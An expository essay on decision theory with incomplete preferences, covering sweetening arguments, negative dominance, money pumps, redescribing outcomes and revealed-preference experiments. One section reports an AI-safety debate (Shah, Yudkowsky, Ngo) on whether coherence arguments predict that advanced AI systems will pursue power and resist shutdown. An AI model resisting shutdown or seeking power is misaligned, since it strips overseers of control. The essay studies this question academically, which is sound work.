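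A defender of the deferential argument might limit deference to attitudes that decide what to choose. But if you can bet on heads, bet on tails or not bet, declining both bets can be the only rational choice, even though with full information you would prefer one of them to not betting. Francis and Gustafsson conclude that the argument needs a reason to treat the absence of a preference as special, and nobody has supplied a good one.

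Schoenfield's argument depends instead on the purpose of choosing. If we choose in order to get outcomes we prefer, perhaps a state should count in favour of a gamble when we prefer its outcome there, and count as neutral when there is a gap. Francis and Gustafsson point out that this would support a stricter rule, on which we should prefer one gamble to another if its outcome is preferred in some state and dispreferred in none. They then compare three gambles over three equally likely states.

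| Gamble | First state | Second state | Third state |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| G₁ | law plus $1 | music | law |
| G₂ | law | law plus $1 | music |
| G₃ | music | law | law plus $1 |

In the first state the chooser prefers G₁'s outcome to G₂'s, and in the other two there is a gap, so the stricter rule requires them to prefer G₁ to G₂. It also requires them to prefer G₂ to G₃ because of the second state, and G₃ to G₁ because of the third. These strict preferences form a cycle, even though all three gambles offer the same chances of the same contracts. The stronger principle of Bales and colleagues has a similar problem, because it would require the same cycle in pairwise choices.

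The cycle refutes the stricter rule but not statewise maximality, which only permits choices. A defender can therefore accept statewise maximality without the stricter rule, but needs a reason for doing so other than the idea that gaps count as neutral.

Francis and Gustafsson suggest counting the considerations for and against each outcome instead. Suppose law pays $60,000 more than music, and music is more fulfilling. The plain envelope is more fulfilling on tails, and the sweetened one is more fulfilling by the same amount on heads, so neither has the advantage in fulfilment. The plain envelope pays $59,999 more on heads, but the sweetened one pays $60,001 more on tails, so the sweetened one has the advantage in pay. This is a good answer to Schoenfield because it appeals only to what the chooser cares about in the careers themselves, but it assumes that we can weigh a gain in fulfilment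 on heads against an equal loss on tails.

### From transitivity and the sure-thing principle

Francis and Gustafsson argue directly against statewise maximality, using transitivity and the sure-thing principle. Under the sure-thing principle, if two gambles have the same outcome in some states, the agent's preference between them should depend only on the remaining states. Francis and Gustafsson also assume that an agent doesn't mind which side of a coin yields which prize when one prize is at least as good as the other in every respect the agent cares about. Law and unemployment are such a pair, as are music and unemployment, if we suppose that unemployment is worse than either career in every respect.

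The argument uses four gambles, again over three equally likely states.

| Gamble | First state | Second state | Third state |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | law | music | unemployment |
| 2 | unemployment | music | law |
| 3 | music | unemployment | law |
| 4 | music | law | unemployment |

Gambles 1 and 2 both give music in the second state and differ only in swapping law and unemployment, so the chooser is indifferent between them. The chooser is also indifferent between gambles 2 and 3, which differ only in swapping music and unemployment, and between gambles 3 and 4, which differ only in swapping law and unemployment. By transitivity, the chooser is indifferent between gambles 1 and 4. Both give unemployment in the third state, so that state can be set aside. The chooser must then be indifferent between a coin flip that gives law on heads and music on tails and one that gives music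 on heads and law on tails.

So the chooser is indifferent between the plain envelope and a second one that holds music on heads and law on tails. The sweetened envelope holds a dollar more than the second one however the coin lands, so the chooser must prefer it to both.

This argument does not rank law against music. Anyone who resists it will probably have to reject the sure-thing principle, since it would be strange to care which side of the coin means unemployment. Gustafsson's money pumps do little to support the principle here, because his argument for the strong form of independence assumes completeness. But the principle is plausible without them, and the case for taking the dollar is stronger than the case for refusing it.

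### Marbles, matchsticks and negative dominance

One can accept all this and still think that a preference between gambles must rest on a preference between some of their outcomes. According to Lederman's principle of negative dominance, an agent who prefers one gamble to another prefers at least one possible outcome of the first to at least one possible outcome of the second. These outcomes may occur in different states, so the principle allows the chooser to prefer the sweetened envelope because they prefer law plus $1 to law.

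Lederman's example is Mira, who loves marbles and matchsticks for different reasons. She always wants more of either, but she cannot rank some trades against keeping what she has, such as giving up two marbles for four matchsticks or two matchsticks for four marbles. Lederman offers her the Hard Game, in which a coin toss decides which of these two trades she makes.

On average, the Hard Game gives Mira one more marble and one more matchstick than she has now. She values each good linearly, so her tenth marble matters as much as her fourth, and she neither likes nor dislikes risk. She would happily accept a free marble and a free matchstick, so it seems she should prefer the game to what she has. But she doesn't prefer either of its prizes to what she has, so negative dominance implies she should not prefer the game.

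At first Lederman found it obvious that the appeal to averages was wrong. If Mira could choose between keeping what she has and making either trade, she would have no preference. It would be bizarre if she formed one as soon as someone took that choice away and tossed a coin between the trades. A proof with a weaker assumption about averages convinced him that there was a real puzzle. It assumes only that Mira is indifferent between a gamble and its average when the gamble's prizes differ in just one of the two goods.

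In the table, the first number is the change in matchsticks and the second is the change in marbles.

| Gamble | Equally likely prizes | Compared with what Mira has |
| --- | --- | --- |
| die roll | (4, 0), (−4, 0), (0, 4), (0, −4) | indifferent |
| improved die roll | (4, 0), (−4, 4), (0, 4), (4, −4) | preferred |
| Hard Game | (−2, 4), (4, −2) | preferred |

Mira is indifferent between what she has and an even chance of gaining or losing four matchsticks, and the same goes for marbles. The die roll is an even mixture of these two gambles, so by independence she is also indifferent between the die roll and what she has. The improved die roll adds four marbles to one of the losing outcomes and four matchsticks to the other, so she prefers it to what she has.

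Two prizes in the improved roll, (−4, 4) and (0, 4), differ only in matchsticks, and their average is (−2, 4). The other two, (4, 0) and (4, −4), differ only in marbles, and their average is (4, −2). Independence lets us replace each pair with its average, which turns the improved roll into the Hard Game. Mira must therefore prefer the Hard Game to what she has, contrary to negative dominance.

The result doesn't depend on Mira's exact tastes. Lederman shows that it still holds if she is willing to exchange marbles for matchsticks at some rates, as long as gaps remain in the right places. It also holds if she is averse to risk, provided that each gamble over a single good is worth some definite amount of that good, between the gamble's best and worst prizes, and that suitable gambles match the amounts in between. But independence and negative dominance are compatible if we drop such assumptions.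 In Lederman's example, the set of utility functions contains every function that never falls as either good increases. An agent with that set has so few preferences that it can't rank keeping what it has against a coin toss to gain a hundred matchsticks or lose one.

The same setting creates more trouble for statewise maximality. Suppose one gamble loses four matchsticks on heads and gains four on tails, while another loses two marbles on heads and gains four on tails. The first averages zero and the second averages a gain of one marble, so Mira should prefer the second. But she plausibly doesn't prefer losing two marbles to losing four matchsticks, or gaining four marbles to gaining four matchsticks. Statewise maximality would then permit her to take the first gamble, even though each gamble involves only one good and she knows how to value both gambles.

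### A job offer with a mystery package

Francis and Gustafsson test negative dominance with a more familiar choice. A new employee can take a salary of $160,000 with 35 days of vacation, or toss a coin for either $100,000 with 55 days or $200,000 with 5 days. The coin toss averages $150,000 and 30 days, less of both than the sure package. Someone who values both money and vacation linearly would presumably prefer the sure package to the coin toss, even if they didn't prefer it to either of the toss's possible outcomes. That preference violates negative dominance.

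We can see why it is reasonable if we suppose the employee thinks a day of vacation is worth between $1,000 and $4,000 but has no settled view of where in that range.

| Value of a day | Sure package | $100,000 and 55 days | $200,000 and 5 days | Average of the coin toss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $1,000 | $195,000 | $155,000 | $205,000 | $180,000 |
| $2,000 | $230,000 | $210,000 | $210,000 | $210,000 |
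| $4,000 | $300,000 | $320,000 | $220,000 | $270,000 |

The sure package isn't better than the high salary at every rate, nor better than the long vacation at every rate, so there is a gap between it and each of them. But at every rate it is better than the coin toss and better than at least one of the two packages, though which one depends on the rate. Negative dominance doesn't account for this, because it requires one pair of packages that the employee ranks the same way at every rate.

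Francis and Gustafsson say that the principle fetishizes overall rankings by ignoring the considerations behind them. Lederman makes the opposite complaint about independence, that it requires Mira to care about a feature of the whole game that doesn't come from a preference for any of its prizes. He finds this requirement easier to accept if value is complete but vague. It could then be definite that the Hard Game is better for Mira than what she has, even though it is indefinite which of its prizes is better. He thinks people who believe in real gaps in value can't use this explanation.

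Another argument for playing is that Mira can expect more of both goods she cares about, so each gives her a reason to play. Lederman objects that averages ignore how the prizes combine the goods, and that Mira will never receive the average prize of one marble and one matchstick. That is true, but the average of an ordinary bet on money is also often a sum that nobody can win, and we don't usually count this against using the average.

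His example of the three-way choice is harder to answer, because Mira may keep what she has when both trades are available but not when a coin will choose between them. Isaac Levi's 1986 rule, which permits an option only if it is best on at least one of the agent's scales, would remove this mismatch. On any scale that values both goods, at least one trade is better than keeping what she has, so the rule forbids keeping it in the three-way choice too. Lederman finds this implausible, since the rule lets her keep what she has when only one of the trades is available.

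### A theory without independence

Lederman also develops a theory for those who want to keep negative dominance. It treats a gamble as equivalent to its average only if the agent can rank all the prizes against one another. In an Easy Game, Mira gains four of each good on heads and loses two of each on tails. The theory requires her to play because she can rank these prizes. It doesn't require her to play the Hard Game, which has the same average, because she can't rank that game's prizes.

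Lederman proves that preferences like Mira's can satisfy this rule together with stochastic dominance and negative dominance. So a chooser can take the sweetened envelope and still decline the Hard Game. Similarly, if the agent who had to choose between options scoring (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) can't rank the two extreme options, the theory doesn't require that agent to value a coin toss between those options at (5, 5). The agent may then be able to choose (4, 4) even when randomising is possible.

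The drawback is that independence fails in unfamiliar ways. In the ordering Lederman uses for the proof, Mira is indifferent between what she has and each half of the die roll, but not between what she has and the whole roll. She is also indifferent between each half of the improved roll and the corresponding prize of the Hard Game, but not between the improved roll and the Hard Game themselves. Blocking the argument requires only one of these failures, and Lederman leaves open whether a better theory could avoid the other.

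People who reject independence usually do so because they think it can be rational to be averse to risk. But they normally allow risk-neutral agents to satisfy independence, so their reason doesn't explain why this theory requires a risk-neutral Mira to violate it. Lederman hasn't found an explanation, and remains undecided between independence and negative dominance. Without an explanation, the theory shows that negative dominance is tenable but gives little reason to prefer it.

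### Gambles that affect two people

*Share the Sugar* (Tarsney, Lederman and Spears 2024), later retitled *A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness*, uses negative dominance to argue that there are no gaps in value. Suppose a coin toss will decide the careers of a sister and brother, and neither career would be better for either of them.

| | Heads | Tails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| first lottery | law for her, music for him | music for her, law for him |
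| second lottery | law plus $1 for both | music for both |

The second lottery gives each sibling the same chance of music as the first, but replaces the chance of law with an equal chance of law plus $1. It therefore seems better for both of them and so, by a principle Tarsney and colleagues call Personal Good, better overall. But if law and music are unranked for each sibling, each outcome of the second lottery is plausibly unranked against each outcome of the first. Negative dominance then implies that the second lottery is not better.

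The argument also assumes that when two outcomes differ only in one person's life, and the two possible lives are unranked for that person, the outcomes are unranked overall. It further assumes that a slight change to somebody's life can leave the relevant gaps in the ranking in place. Both assumptions are hard to deny for anyone who accepts such gaps. The construction also works with groups in place of siblings, so it is a problem for some uses of Parfit's idea that large populations may be only roughly comparable.

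The two main principles can conflict even when value is complete, which is an independent reason to doubt that both hold without exception. Tarsney and colleagues describe a lottery with infinitely many possible outcomes. In the first, one person exists and has a bad life. In each later outcome, everyone from the previous outcome has a good life, and a new group with one more member than all of them combined has a bad life. If a good life counts as 1 and a bad life as −1, the total is always −1. The first outcome has a probability of one-third, and each later outcome is two-thirds as likely as the one before, so each person, if they exist, has a two-thirds chance of a good life.

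A second lottery reverses the good and bad lives. The total is then always 1, but each person has only a one-third chance of a good life. Personal Good favours the first lottery, and negative dominance forbids that preference if we judge outcomes by their totals. This example has no gaps, so gaps can't be the cause of the conflict.

An egalitarian might reject Personal Good because it ignores whether people end up equally well off. Tarsney and colleagues point out that this objection has no obvious connection with gaps, and think that someone who believes in gaps would more naturally reject negative dominance. They suggest replacing it with a weaker principle, under which one lottery is better than another only if, on every acceptable way of completing the ranking, some outcome of the first is better than some outcome of the second. The siblings' second lottery passes this test. If a completion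 ranks law at least as high as music, then law plus $1 for both siblings is better than one sibling in each career. If it ranks music higher, then music for both is better. The sure package in the job offer and the Hard Game also pass.

The weaker principle keeps much of the appeal of the original. With complete preferences, negative dominance follows from the widely accepted principle that if every outcome of one gamble is at least as good as every outcome of another, the first gamble is at least as good. When preferences have gaps, "not preferred" no longer means "at most as good", so negative dominance loses this support. These conflicts therefore seem to count more against negative dominance than against gaps.

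Defenders of incomplete preferences still face a problem. Ryan Doody's *Hard Choices Made Harder* builds on opaque sweetening to show that no decision theory for agents with such preferences can satisfy every one of a handful of independently plausible constraints. An agent with complete preferences can satisfy both independence and negative dominance, and Lederman counts his own puzzle as some evidence for completeness. He doesn't think it is strong evidence, because how good a life is depends on the friendship, happiness and achievement in it, and the value of a gamble over lives is a further, less basic matter. Similarly, it may be hard to say what a casino bet is worth, but that doesn't make us doubt that we can compare two bundles of dollar bills.

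## The objection that any behaviour maximises something

The arguments about brokers and gambles treat an agent with preferential gaps as different from one that maximises expected utility. An objector can reply that, whatever an agent does, some utility function ranks that behaviour highest, so an agent with gaps is a maximiser too. If so, Thornley and Petersen haven't shown how an agent can keep gaps and avoid losses. They have only described ordinary maximisers in unusual terms.

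### A utility function for every policy

The objection relies on a utility function that we can construct for any agent. A history is everything that happens from beginning to end, including what the agent does. A policy specifies what the agent would do at every point it might reach. We assign a utility of 1 to every history in which the agent always follows its policy, and 0 to every other history. An agent that follows its policy is then certain to get 1, the highest possible utility, so it maximises expected utility.

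Suppose the career chooser refuses the broker's first two offers and takes music at the third. The meeting could have gone in five ways.

| What the chooser does | Final contract | Constructed utility |
| --- | --- | --- |
| accepts the first offer | law minus $1 | 0 |
| refuses one offer, accepts the second | law minus $2 | 0 |
| refuses two offers, accepts the third | music | 1 |
| refuses three offers, accepts the fourth | music minus $1 | 0 |
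| refuses all four offers | law | 0 |

For a chooser who paid at the first offer, the 1 would be in the top row. When chance plays a part, more than one history can get a 1. If the policy is to audition for the orchestra and take the clerk's job after a failure, then both a successful audition and a failed one followed by the clerk's job get a 1.

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah used a version that gives the agent a point for each step at which it follows its policy. This version needs a correction if the agent can affect the number of steps. In the example, the chooser earns three points by taking music at the third offer. They would also earn three by refusing music and then following the policy at the fourth offer, and four if they could also follow it at a fifth. Scoring whole histories avoids this problem. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*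 points out that the basic observation is older than Shah's use of it.

### The agent as a black box

In the comments on *There are no coherence theorems*, one reader similarly objected that an agent following Thornley's policy has a memory and gaps in its preferences, but from the outside seems to value equally the goods it first hesitated between. Another added that decision theory treats agents as black boxes, so only their choices matter, not whether they make up their minds as they go or have all their preferences set in advance.

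The objection is right that decision theory could ignore a gap that made no difference to what an agent would do in any possible situation. But gaps can affect what an agent does. Suppose the chooser would make each of the following choices if it were the only one they ever faced.

| Options | Choice | What a utility function over contracts would need |
| --- | --- | --- |
| law, law minus $1 | always law | u(law) > u(law minus $1) |
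| music, music minus $1 | always music | u(music) > u(music minus $1) |
| law, music minus $1 | music minus $1 | u(music minus $1) ≥ u(law) |
| music, law minus $1 | law minus $1 | u(law minus $1) ≥ u(music) |

The chooser's preferences permit all four choices, and so does Thornley's policy, because in each case the chooser has not yet turned anything down. But the four conditions in the last column can't all be true. If we follow the inequalities from music minus $1 through law, law minus $1 and music, music minus $1 would need a higher utility than itself. So the choices alone show that no utility function over contracts fits this chooser.

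Such a function fits some agents with gaps, so the commenters are right about those agents but not about gaps in general. For example, if the chooser would take the musical job in both of the last two rows, we could assign 4 to music, 3 to music minus $1, 2 to law and 1 to law minus $1. To fit the chooser in the table, the commenters have to describe the outcomes more finely, as the construction with histories does, so that the same legal contract has a high utility when the alternative is law minus $1 and a low one when the alternative is music minus $1.

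### What the construction gives up

The constructed function fits the chooser's behaviour but not their preferences. It gives both law and law minus $2 a utility of 0, although the chooser prefers law. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's utilities are also cardinal, so the function implies that the chooser would give up the certainty of keeping law for a one-in-a-thousand chance of refusing two offers and getting music, with law minus $2 as the likely result, which hardly anyone would do.

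The objector can answer that a choice involving this gamble belongs to a different history, and construct a new function that covers it, but only after learning what the chooser would do. Since such a function can be constructed for any possible behaviour, its existence gives us no reason to expect one behaviour rather than another. An ordinary utility function is useful because it is compact. With ten outcomes, ten numbers are enough to settle the choice between any two of the infinitely many lotteries over them, whereas the constructed function only repeats the policy we started with.

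The construction also removes the threat of domination. Thornley replied to the commenters with the example of an agent that pays a dollar to swap vanilla ice cream for strawberry, another to swap strawberry for chocolate, and a third to swap chocolate for vanilla. The agent has lost three dollars for nothing if its preferences are about flavours, but it may have got what it wanted if they are about sequences of trades. The same goes for the candidate who paid the dean $60 and ended up with the original professorship. We can't say that either chose a dominated plan until we say what their preferences are about, and once we do, we can also find agents that violate completeness.

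Amos Tversky warned in 1975 that if we may interpret consequences however we like, we can always satisfy the axioms of decision theory, but the theory is then empty both as a description and as a standard (quoted in Baccelli and Mongin, 2021, *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*). Howard Raiffa had complained in 1968 that, with such flexibility, "no longer is zero the same as zero".

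The defender of completeness therefore faces a dilemma. If outcomes may be as detailed as whole histories, the career chooser and the dean's candidate both maximise a utility function. But then nobody is ever exploited, so the threat of exploitation gives nobody a reason to change their preferences. If outcomes are only jobs and salaries, the candidate suffers a real loss, but the career chooser's four choices don't fit any utility function. The defender then needs an argument that those choices are irrational, which takes something like Gustafsson's four-offer pump, with all its assumptions. The defender can't legitimately describe outcomes coarsely to show that the candidate is exploited and then finely to show that the career chooser maximises a utility function.

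### Broome's requirements of indifference

A middle way would allow some fine distinctions between outcomes and exclude others. Broome proposed one in *Weighing Goods* (1991), in response to a problem about transitivity. *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* (Mamou 2018) reconstructs the problem. Maurice prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. These preferences form a cycle if staying at home is a single outcome. But Maurice says that staying at home is cowardly when he could have gone mountaineering, and not when he could have gone to Rome. If these are two different outcomes, he can rank all four consistently, from best to worst: staying at home instead of going to Rome, visiting Rome, mountaineering, and staying at home instead of going mountaineering.

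Broome at first leaves open whether Maurice is rational, but he worries that anyone with cyclic preferences could defend them in the same way, so that transitivity would no longer rule out any preferences. He suggests two remedies. We can treat outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one of them. Or we can accept the finer description but hold that rationality requires people to be indifferent between some of the outcomes it distinguishes. If it isn't rational to care which alternative one gave up by staying at home, either remedy makes Maurice's preferences cyclic again.

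Both remedies have drawbacks. Broome uses "moderate Humeanism", after David Hume, for the view that rationality requires only that a person's preferences be consistent with each other, and that no single preference is irrational in itself. He argues that a moderate Humean can't accept a requirement of indifference, because it forbids particular preferences. Without such a requirement, he says, consistency doesn't limit the preferences that people could act on. Maurice, for example, can never choose between the two versions of staying at home, so he can claim whatever preference between them removes his cycle. Mamou replies that the standard theory already assumes a description that captures everything relevant to the agent, and that a separate theory is needed to determine which descriptions are legitimate.

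Unlike Maurice, the career chooser has no reason for the distinction, because a legal contract with the same pay and colleagues is no better for having been offered beside a slightly worse one. If rationality requires indifference here, we can't represent the four choices by giving the same contract different utilities. Broome's remedy keeps the axioms from being empty, but it also confirms that the chooser violates completeness. It leaves open whether that violation is irrational.

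James Dreier thought Broome's remedy too strict and looked instead to what the agent cares about. On his view, Maurice's preferences would be irrational if he had not noticed the cycle, or had noticed it and not minded. They are acceptable if he would prefer staying at home after turning down Rome to going mountaineering, even though nobody could offer him that choice. Mamou objects that for some people this test checks the wrong preference. Mauricette has the same cycle as Maurice, but hers comes from getting homesick in Rome when she knows she could have stayed at home. She has no special feeling about refusing to go mountaineering, so she fails Dreier's test, though her preferences seem just as reasonable as his.

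Baccelli and Mongin also think that, if we have to adopt a rule, it should be based on the agent's actual preferences. A distinction that would make someone's choices rational may have nothing to do with why they made them. These preferences can be hard to discover. We can ask a polite guest whether politeness matters to them, but people may not be able to say how they distinguish the outcomes of a complicated gamble. The career chooser cares, by stipulation, about the careers and the pay, so Dreier's approach and Broome's both imply that the alternative on offer doesn't create a new outcome.

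### Gustafsson's rule for when outcomes are the same

Gustafsson needs a rule of this kind because an agent with cyclic preferences could try to escape the dean's revised pump by redescribing the payment. The candidate might like the full professorship minus $20, but dislike the full professorship minus $20 when they could have kept it for free. *Money-Pump Arguments* answers that we should treat two final outcomes as the same if and only if rationality requires indifference between getting one for certain and getting the other for certain. Gustafsson holds that it is irrational to care, for its own sake, about having been money-pumped, so the two descriptions refer to the same outcome.

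He applies the rule to an example like Maurice's. Rationality permits caring about cowardice but not about which alternative was available, so staying at home instead of going to Rome is the same outcome as staying at home without being a coward. A person can face a choice between that outcome and mountaineering, so a broker can exploit anyone whose preferences still form a cycle under this description.

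The rule might seem to give inconsistent results. If you can't taste the difference between coffee with one lump of sugar and coffee with two, or between two lumps and three, rationality arguably requires indifference in both cases. The rule would then make one lump the same outcome as two, and two the same as three, even though you can taste the difference between one and three. Gustafsson replies that you can tell one lump from two indirectly, because one tastes different from three and two doesn't. That difference is enough for them to count as separate outcomes under the rule.

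Gustafsson's rule and Broome's first remedy give different results if rationality allows someone to have a gap between two outcomes but not to prefer either. Broome's remedy treats them as one outcome because no preference between them is rational, while Gustafsson's rule treats them as two because rationality doesn't require indifference. It is hard to think of a convincing example, but Gustafsson's wording is safer in a dispute about completeness because it doesn't merge two outcomes that someone might reasonably be unable to rank.

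A defender of gaps can accept Gustafsson's rule, which keeps contracts and salaries as the outcomes in the broker's scheme. On that description, the chooser in the table isn't a maximiser. The rule also can't show that gaps are irrational, because it depends on a prior judgement about which differences a rational person is permitted to care about. The judgement that a rational person isn't permitted to care about being money-pumped doesn't settle whether they must rank law against music.

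### Saving an axiom too easily

Even a sensible redescription may achieve little. In an example from the economist Amartya Sen, a polite guest avoids taking the largest piece of cake. Offered three pieces, the guest takes the middle-sized one, but takes the smallest when only the smaller two are on offer. This violates a basic consistency condition, that an option chosen from a larger set should still be chosen from a smaller set that contains it. If we redescribe each piece by its size rank and include the full set on offer in the description, the two choices no longer have any option in common, so the condition doesn't apply and can't be violated.

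Baccelli and Mongin call this logically trivial. They prefer a principle that implies the polite choice, instead of merely tolerating it, once we describe the options properly. The same criticism applies to the constructed utility function. If every contract counts as a new outcome whenever the alternatives change, no two of the career chooser's choices can conflict, whatever they choose.

Redescriptions can also be incomplete. The person in the earlier example prefers a sure $1 million to a coin toss for $3 million, but reverses that preference once both options include a large chance of nothing. A common defence is that losing the toss after refusing a sure million brings regret, which makes it worse than an ordinary loss. But someone prone to regret should also regret taking the sure million if the toss would have won. Baccelli and Mongin make this point about Maurice Allais's original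 version of the problem. They apply worked-out theories of regret and disappointment to it and find that a theory can preserve the axiom or reproduce the puzzling choices, but not both.

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz would still try to keep the simple rule of maximising expected utility and limit the utility function instead. He allows that for some purposes it may be more convenient to define utility over material goods only and change the rule. He regrets that people call both projects "expected utility theory", and the shared name confuses the dispute about gaps. In the first project, utility covers everything that matters to the agent, and the theory implies little until someone specifies what that may be. In the second, the theory implies definite claims about choices between contracts, and those claims can be false of an agent with gaps.

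### Simple functions and ordinary outcomes

We could limit which utility functions count by requiring them to be simple. A commenter on Thornley's essay conceded that some function fits any behaviour, but said that the less coherent an agent is, the longer its function must be. On this view, a function over whole histories is so long that we should stop treating the system as an agent, just as we don't treat a rock as one. Another reader replied that if someone is easy to describe as an agent with a gap in their preferences, but very hard to describe as a maximiser, we should stop calling them a maximiser but still treat them as an agent.

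The reply seems right, and the simplicity test has a further problem. The constructed function is never much longer than the policy, because we can describe it by stating the policy and assigning a 1 to histories that fit it. For a robot that only twitches, that description is very short. A better test is whether the utility function is much shorter than the policy. For example, "win the game" is far shorter than a list of a chess program's moves. For the career chooser, the shortest description is probably a pair of utility functions, or a rough ranking with gaps, plus whatever habit breaks the ties.

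Shah applied the example of the twitching robot to AI. Writers who expect advanced AI systems to maximise expected utility often go on to predict that such systems will pursue power and resources and resist being shut down. According to *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, Shah argues that any behaviour maximises some utility function but not all behaviour is goal-directed, so an agent can maximise a utility function without being goal-directed. The comment accepts this argument as sound but argues that it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. Thornley's critics used the same construction to defend the claim that capable agents are maximisers, whereas Shah used it to show that we learn almost nothing about such agents from that claim alone.

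Yudkowsky answered that training wouldn't produce an agent that cares about arbitrary histories. Training usually grades an AI system on later outcomes, so a strategy of going round in circles gets a poor grade. Another commenter pointed out that this adds the kind of premise Shah had asked for, that outcomes are what matters to the agent. Shah agrees that people will probably build goal-directed systems, and denies only that the theorems prove it. Yudkowsky's answer is a good reason not to expect an AI like the dean's candidate, but a weaker reason to expect complete preferences, because an agent that follows Petersen's rule never goes round in circles at a loss.

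AI Impacts replies to Shah that what counts as coherent depends on the preferences an agent actually has, not on every function that could fit its behaviour. A critic objected that we still have to infer those preferences from behaviour, since AI Impacts links a preference to a tendency to favour some outcomes over others across a range of circumstances. But such a tendency is more informative than a single history. The career chooser's four choices show one within each profession, where the chooser always takes the better-paid contract, but not between professions.

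The remaining proposal is to limit what utility functions may be about. Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, compared preferences over states of the world at a single time with preferences over whole histories. Suppose an agent pays $50 to travel from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley, and $50 to return to San Francisco. It has wasted $150 if it cares only about where it is, but if it cares about histories, it may enjoy a round trip.

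However, limiting utility to states excludes too much. Someone might want to write a book that at least one person reads every year for a thousand years, and no single moment need contain the evidence of success. A musician may want to play a piece all the way through, and wouldn't be satisfied to play the last note with a false memory of having played the rest. The limit also fails to rule out the traveller's behaviour. The traveller returns to San Francisco slightly older and with new memories, so strictly speaking it never returns to the same state, and its choices never form a cycle. The trips would also be coherent if the traveller were indifferent between all states or had strange beliefs about where each trip would lead.

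Ngo concluded that we would have to group outcomes by the features people consider important, and also exclude excessive indifference and unreasonable beliefs. He thought that the mathematics then no longer supports the prediction that advanced agents will be coherent, and that it is better to talk openly about whether a system pursues goals.

One reader suggested a less subjective grouping, in which two histories count as the same outcome if no process that selects or trains agents in our world is likely to distinguish between them. Two robots that twitch in different random sequences then produce the same outcome, so no utility function can favour one sequence over the other. Ngo replied that this relies on facts about which goals we expect agents to have, and that coherence arguments add little once we have those facts.

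This is a fair criticism of predictions about AI, but it doesn't make the axioms useless. If jobs and salaries are what matter, the dean's candidate has wasted money. By the same standard, the career chooser has wasted nothing by taking music at the third offer, and no utility function fits the choices they would make between the two professions.

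## How observed choice can reveal a gap, and what experiments find

No utility function over contracts fits the career chooser's four choices, but an observer who sees only one of those choices learns little. Suppose the chooser signs with the law firm when the orchestra is also available. They may strictly prefer law, they may be indifferent and have picked at random, or they may have a preferential gap and have picked law because they had to choose. Danan (2005), in *Towards a Positive Economic Theory of Indecisiveness*, explains that if preferences are complete, selecting X when only X and Y are available reveals a weak preference for X, though not whether that preference is strict. Without completeness this inference fails, because someone who can't rank two options may still pick one.

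### A mug, a book and a coin

People choose careers too rarely to produce a pattern, so we can use everyday goods instead. Let A be a mug and B a paperback, and let A+ and B+ be the same goods with ten cents added. An observer offers one person various menus of these goods, many times each, and records every option the person ever chooses.

| Menu | Options the person sometimes takes |
| --- | --- |
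| A+, A | A+ only |
| B+, B | B+ only |
| A, B | A and B |
| A+, B | A+ and B |
| A, B+ | A and B+ |
| A, B, B+ | A and B+ |

The first two rows show that the person wants the coin. The third suggests that they strictly prefer neither the mug nor the book. The sweetening test, which assumes transitivity, rules out indifference because they don't always take A+ over B, so they have a preference gap between the mug and the book.

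The last row breaks the weak axiom of revealed preference, the standard consistency condition for choices. Under this axiom, if a person has ever taken X when Y was available, then X must be acceptable in any menu where X is available and Y is acceptable. This person has taken B when A was available, and A is acceptable in the last menu, so B should be acceptable there too. But they never take B from that menu, because B+ is also available.

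Eliaz and Ok (2006), in *Indifference or indecisiveness*, replace this axiom with a weaker one, the weak axiom of revealed non-inferiority. It requires X to be acceptable in a menu only if, for *every* option acceptable there, the person has somewhere taken X when that option was available. The person with the mug and the book satisfies it. B would have to be acceptable in the last menu only if they had taken it both when A was available and when B+ was available, and they have never taken B when B+ was available.

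If an observer sees a person's choices from all menus and they satisfy the weaker axiom, the observer can describe the person as following maximality with transitive preferences that may be incomplete. *Indifference, indecisiveness, experimentation, and stochastic choice* (Ok and Tserenjigmid, 2022) explains how the observer can then tell gaps from ties. The person is indifferent between two options if neither is strictly preferred and every third option compares in the same way with both. B+ is preferred to B but not to A, so there is a gap between A and B. An observer who had offered only A and B would have had to record a tie.

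Lombardi (2007), in *Essays on behavioural economic theory*, points out that if the observer sees only some menus, a person who maximises an incomplete preference may violate Eliaz and Ok's axiom. On any collection of menus, the axiom holds exactly when some strict ranking places no available option above a chosen one and places at least one chosen option above each rejected one.

The test needs both sweetened goods to rule out the possibility that the person has a single utility scale but doesn't notice small differences. Suppose they strictly prefer one good to another only when its utility is more than 1 unit higher. Utilities of 0 for B, 0.6 for A and 1.1 for B+ then reproduce every row that doesn't include A+. But no utilities reproduce the whole table. A+'s utility must be more than 1 unit above A's and at most 1 unit above B's, so B's utility must be higher than A's, but the same reasoning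 about B+ implies that A's is higher than B's.

The observer can't easily exclude intransitive indifference. A person who strictly prefers A+ to A and B+ to B, but is indifferent between any version of the mug and any version of the book, would make the same choices as someone with a preference gap. Eliaz and Ok's method classifies these choices as a gap because it assumes transitivity, as the small-improvement argument does. More menus of the same kind won't help, since under maximality a gap and a tie permit the same choices. Letting people pay to postpone the choice does help, because someone who is merely indifferent has no reason to pay.

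### Refusing and postponing

In experiments that Amos Tversky and Eldar Shafir published in 1992, many people would take either of two options when it was offered alone, but took neither when they could choose between them. Gerasimou (2015), in *Indecisiveness, Undesirability and Overload Revealed Through Rational Choice Deferral*, explains this by modelling a person who takes an option only if they regard it as at least as good as everything else on the menu, and otherwise defers. A person with a gap between the mug and the book regards neither as at least as good as the other, so they defer.

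People also defer for reasons unrelated to gaps in their preferences, and Gerasimou models two of them. Both models assume complete preferences. In one, the person defers when no option reaches a threshold of desirability, and in the other, when the menu is too complex. If complexity is simply the number of options, these two models and the model with incomplete preferences make different predictions.

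| Why the person defers | Mug alone, or book alone | Mug and book | Long menu, after adding an option better than all the others |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| gap between mug and book | takes it | defers | takes the new option |
| neither is good enough | defers | defers | takes the new option if it is good enough |
| too many options | takes it | takes the preferred one | still defers |

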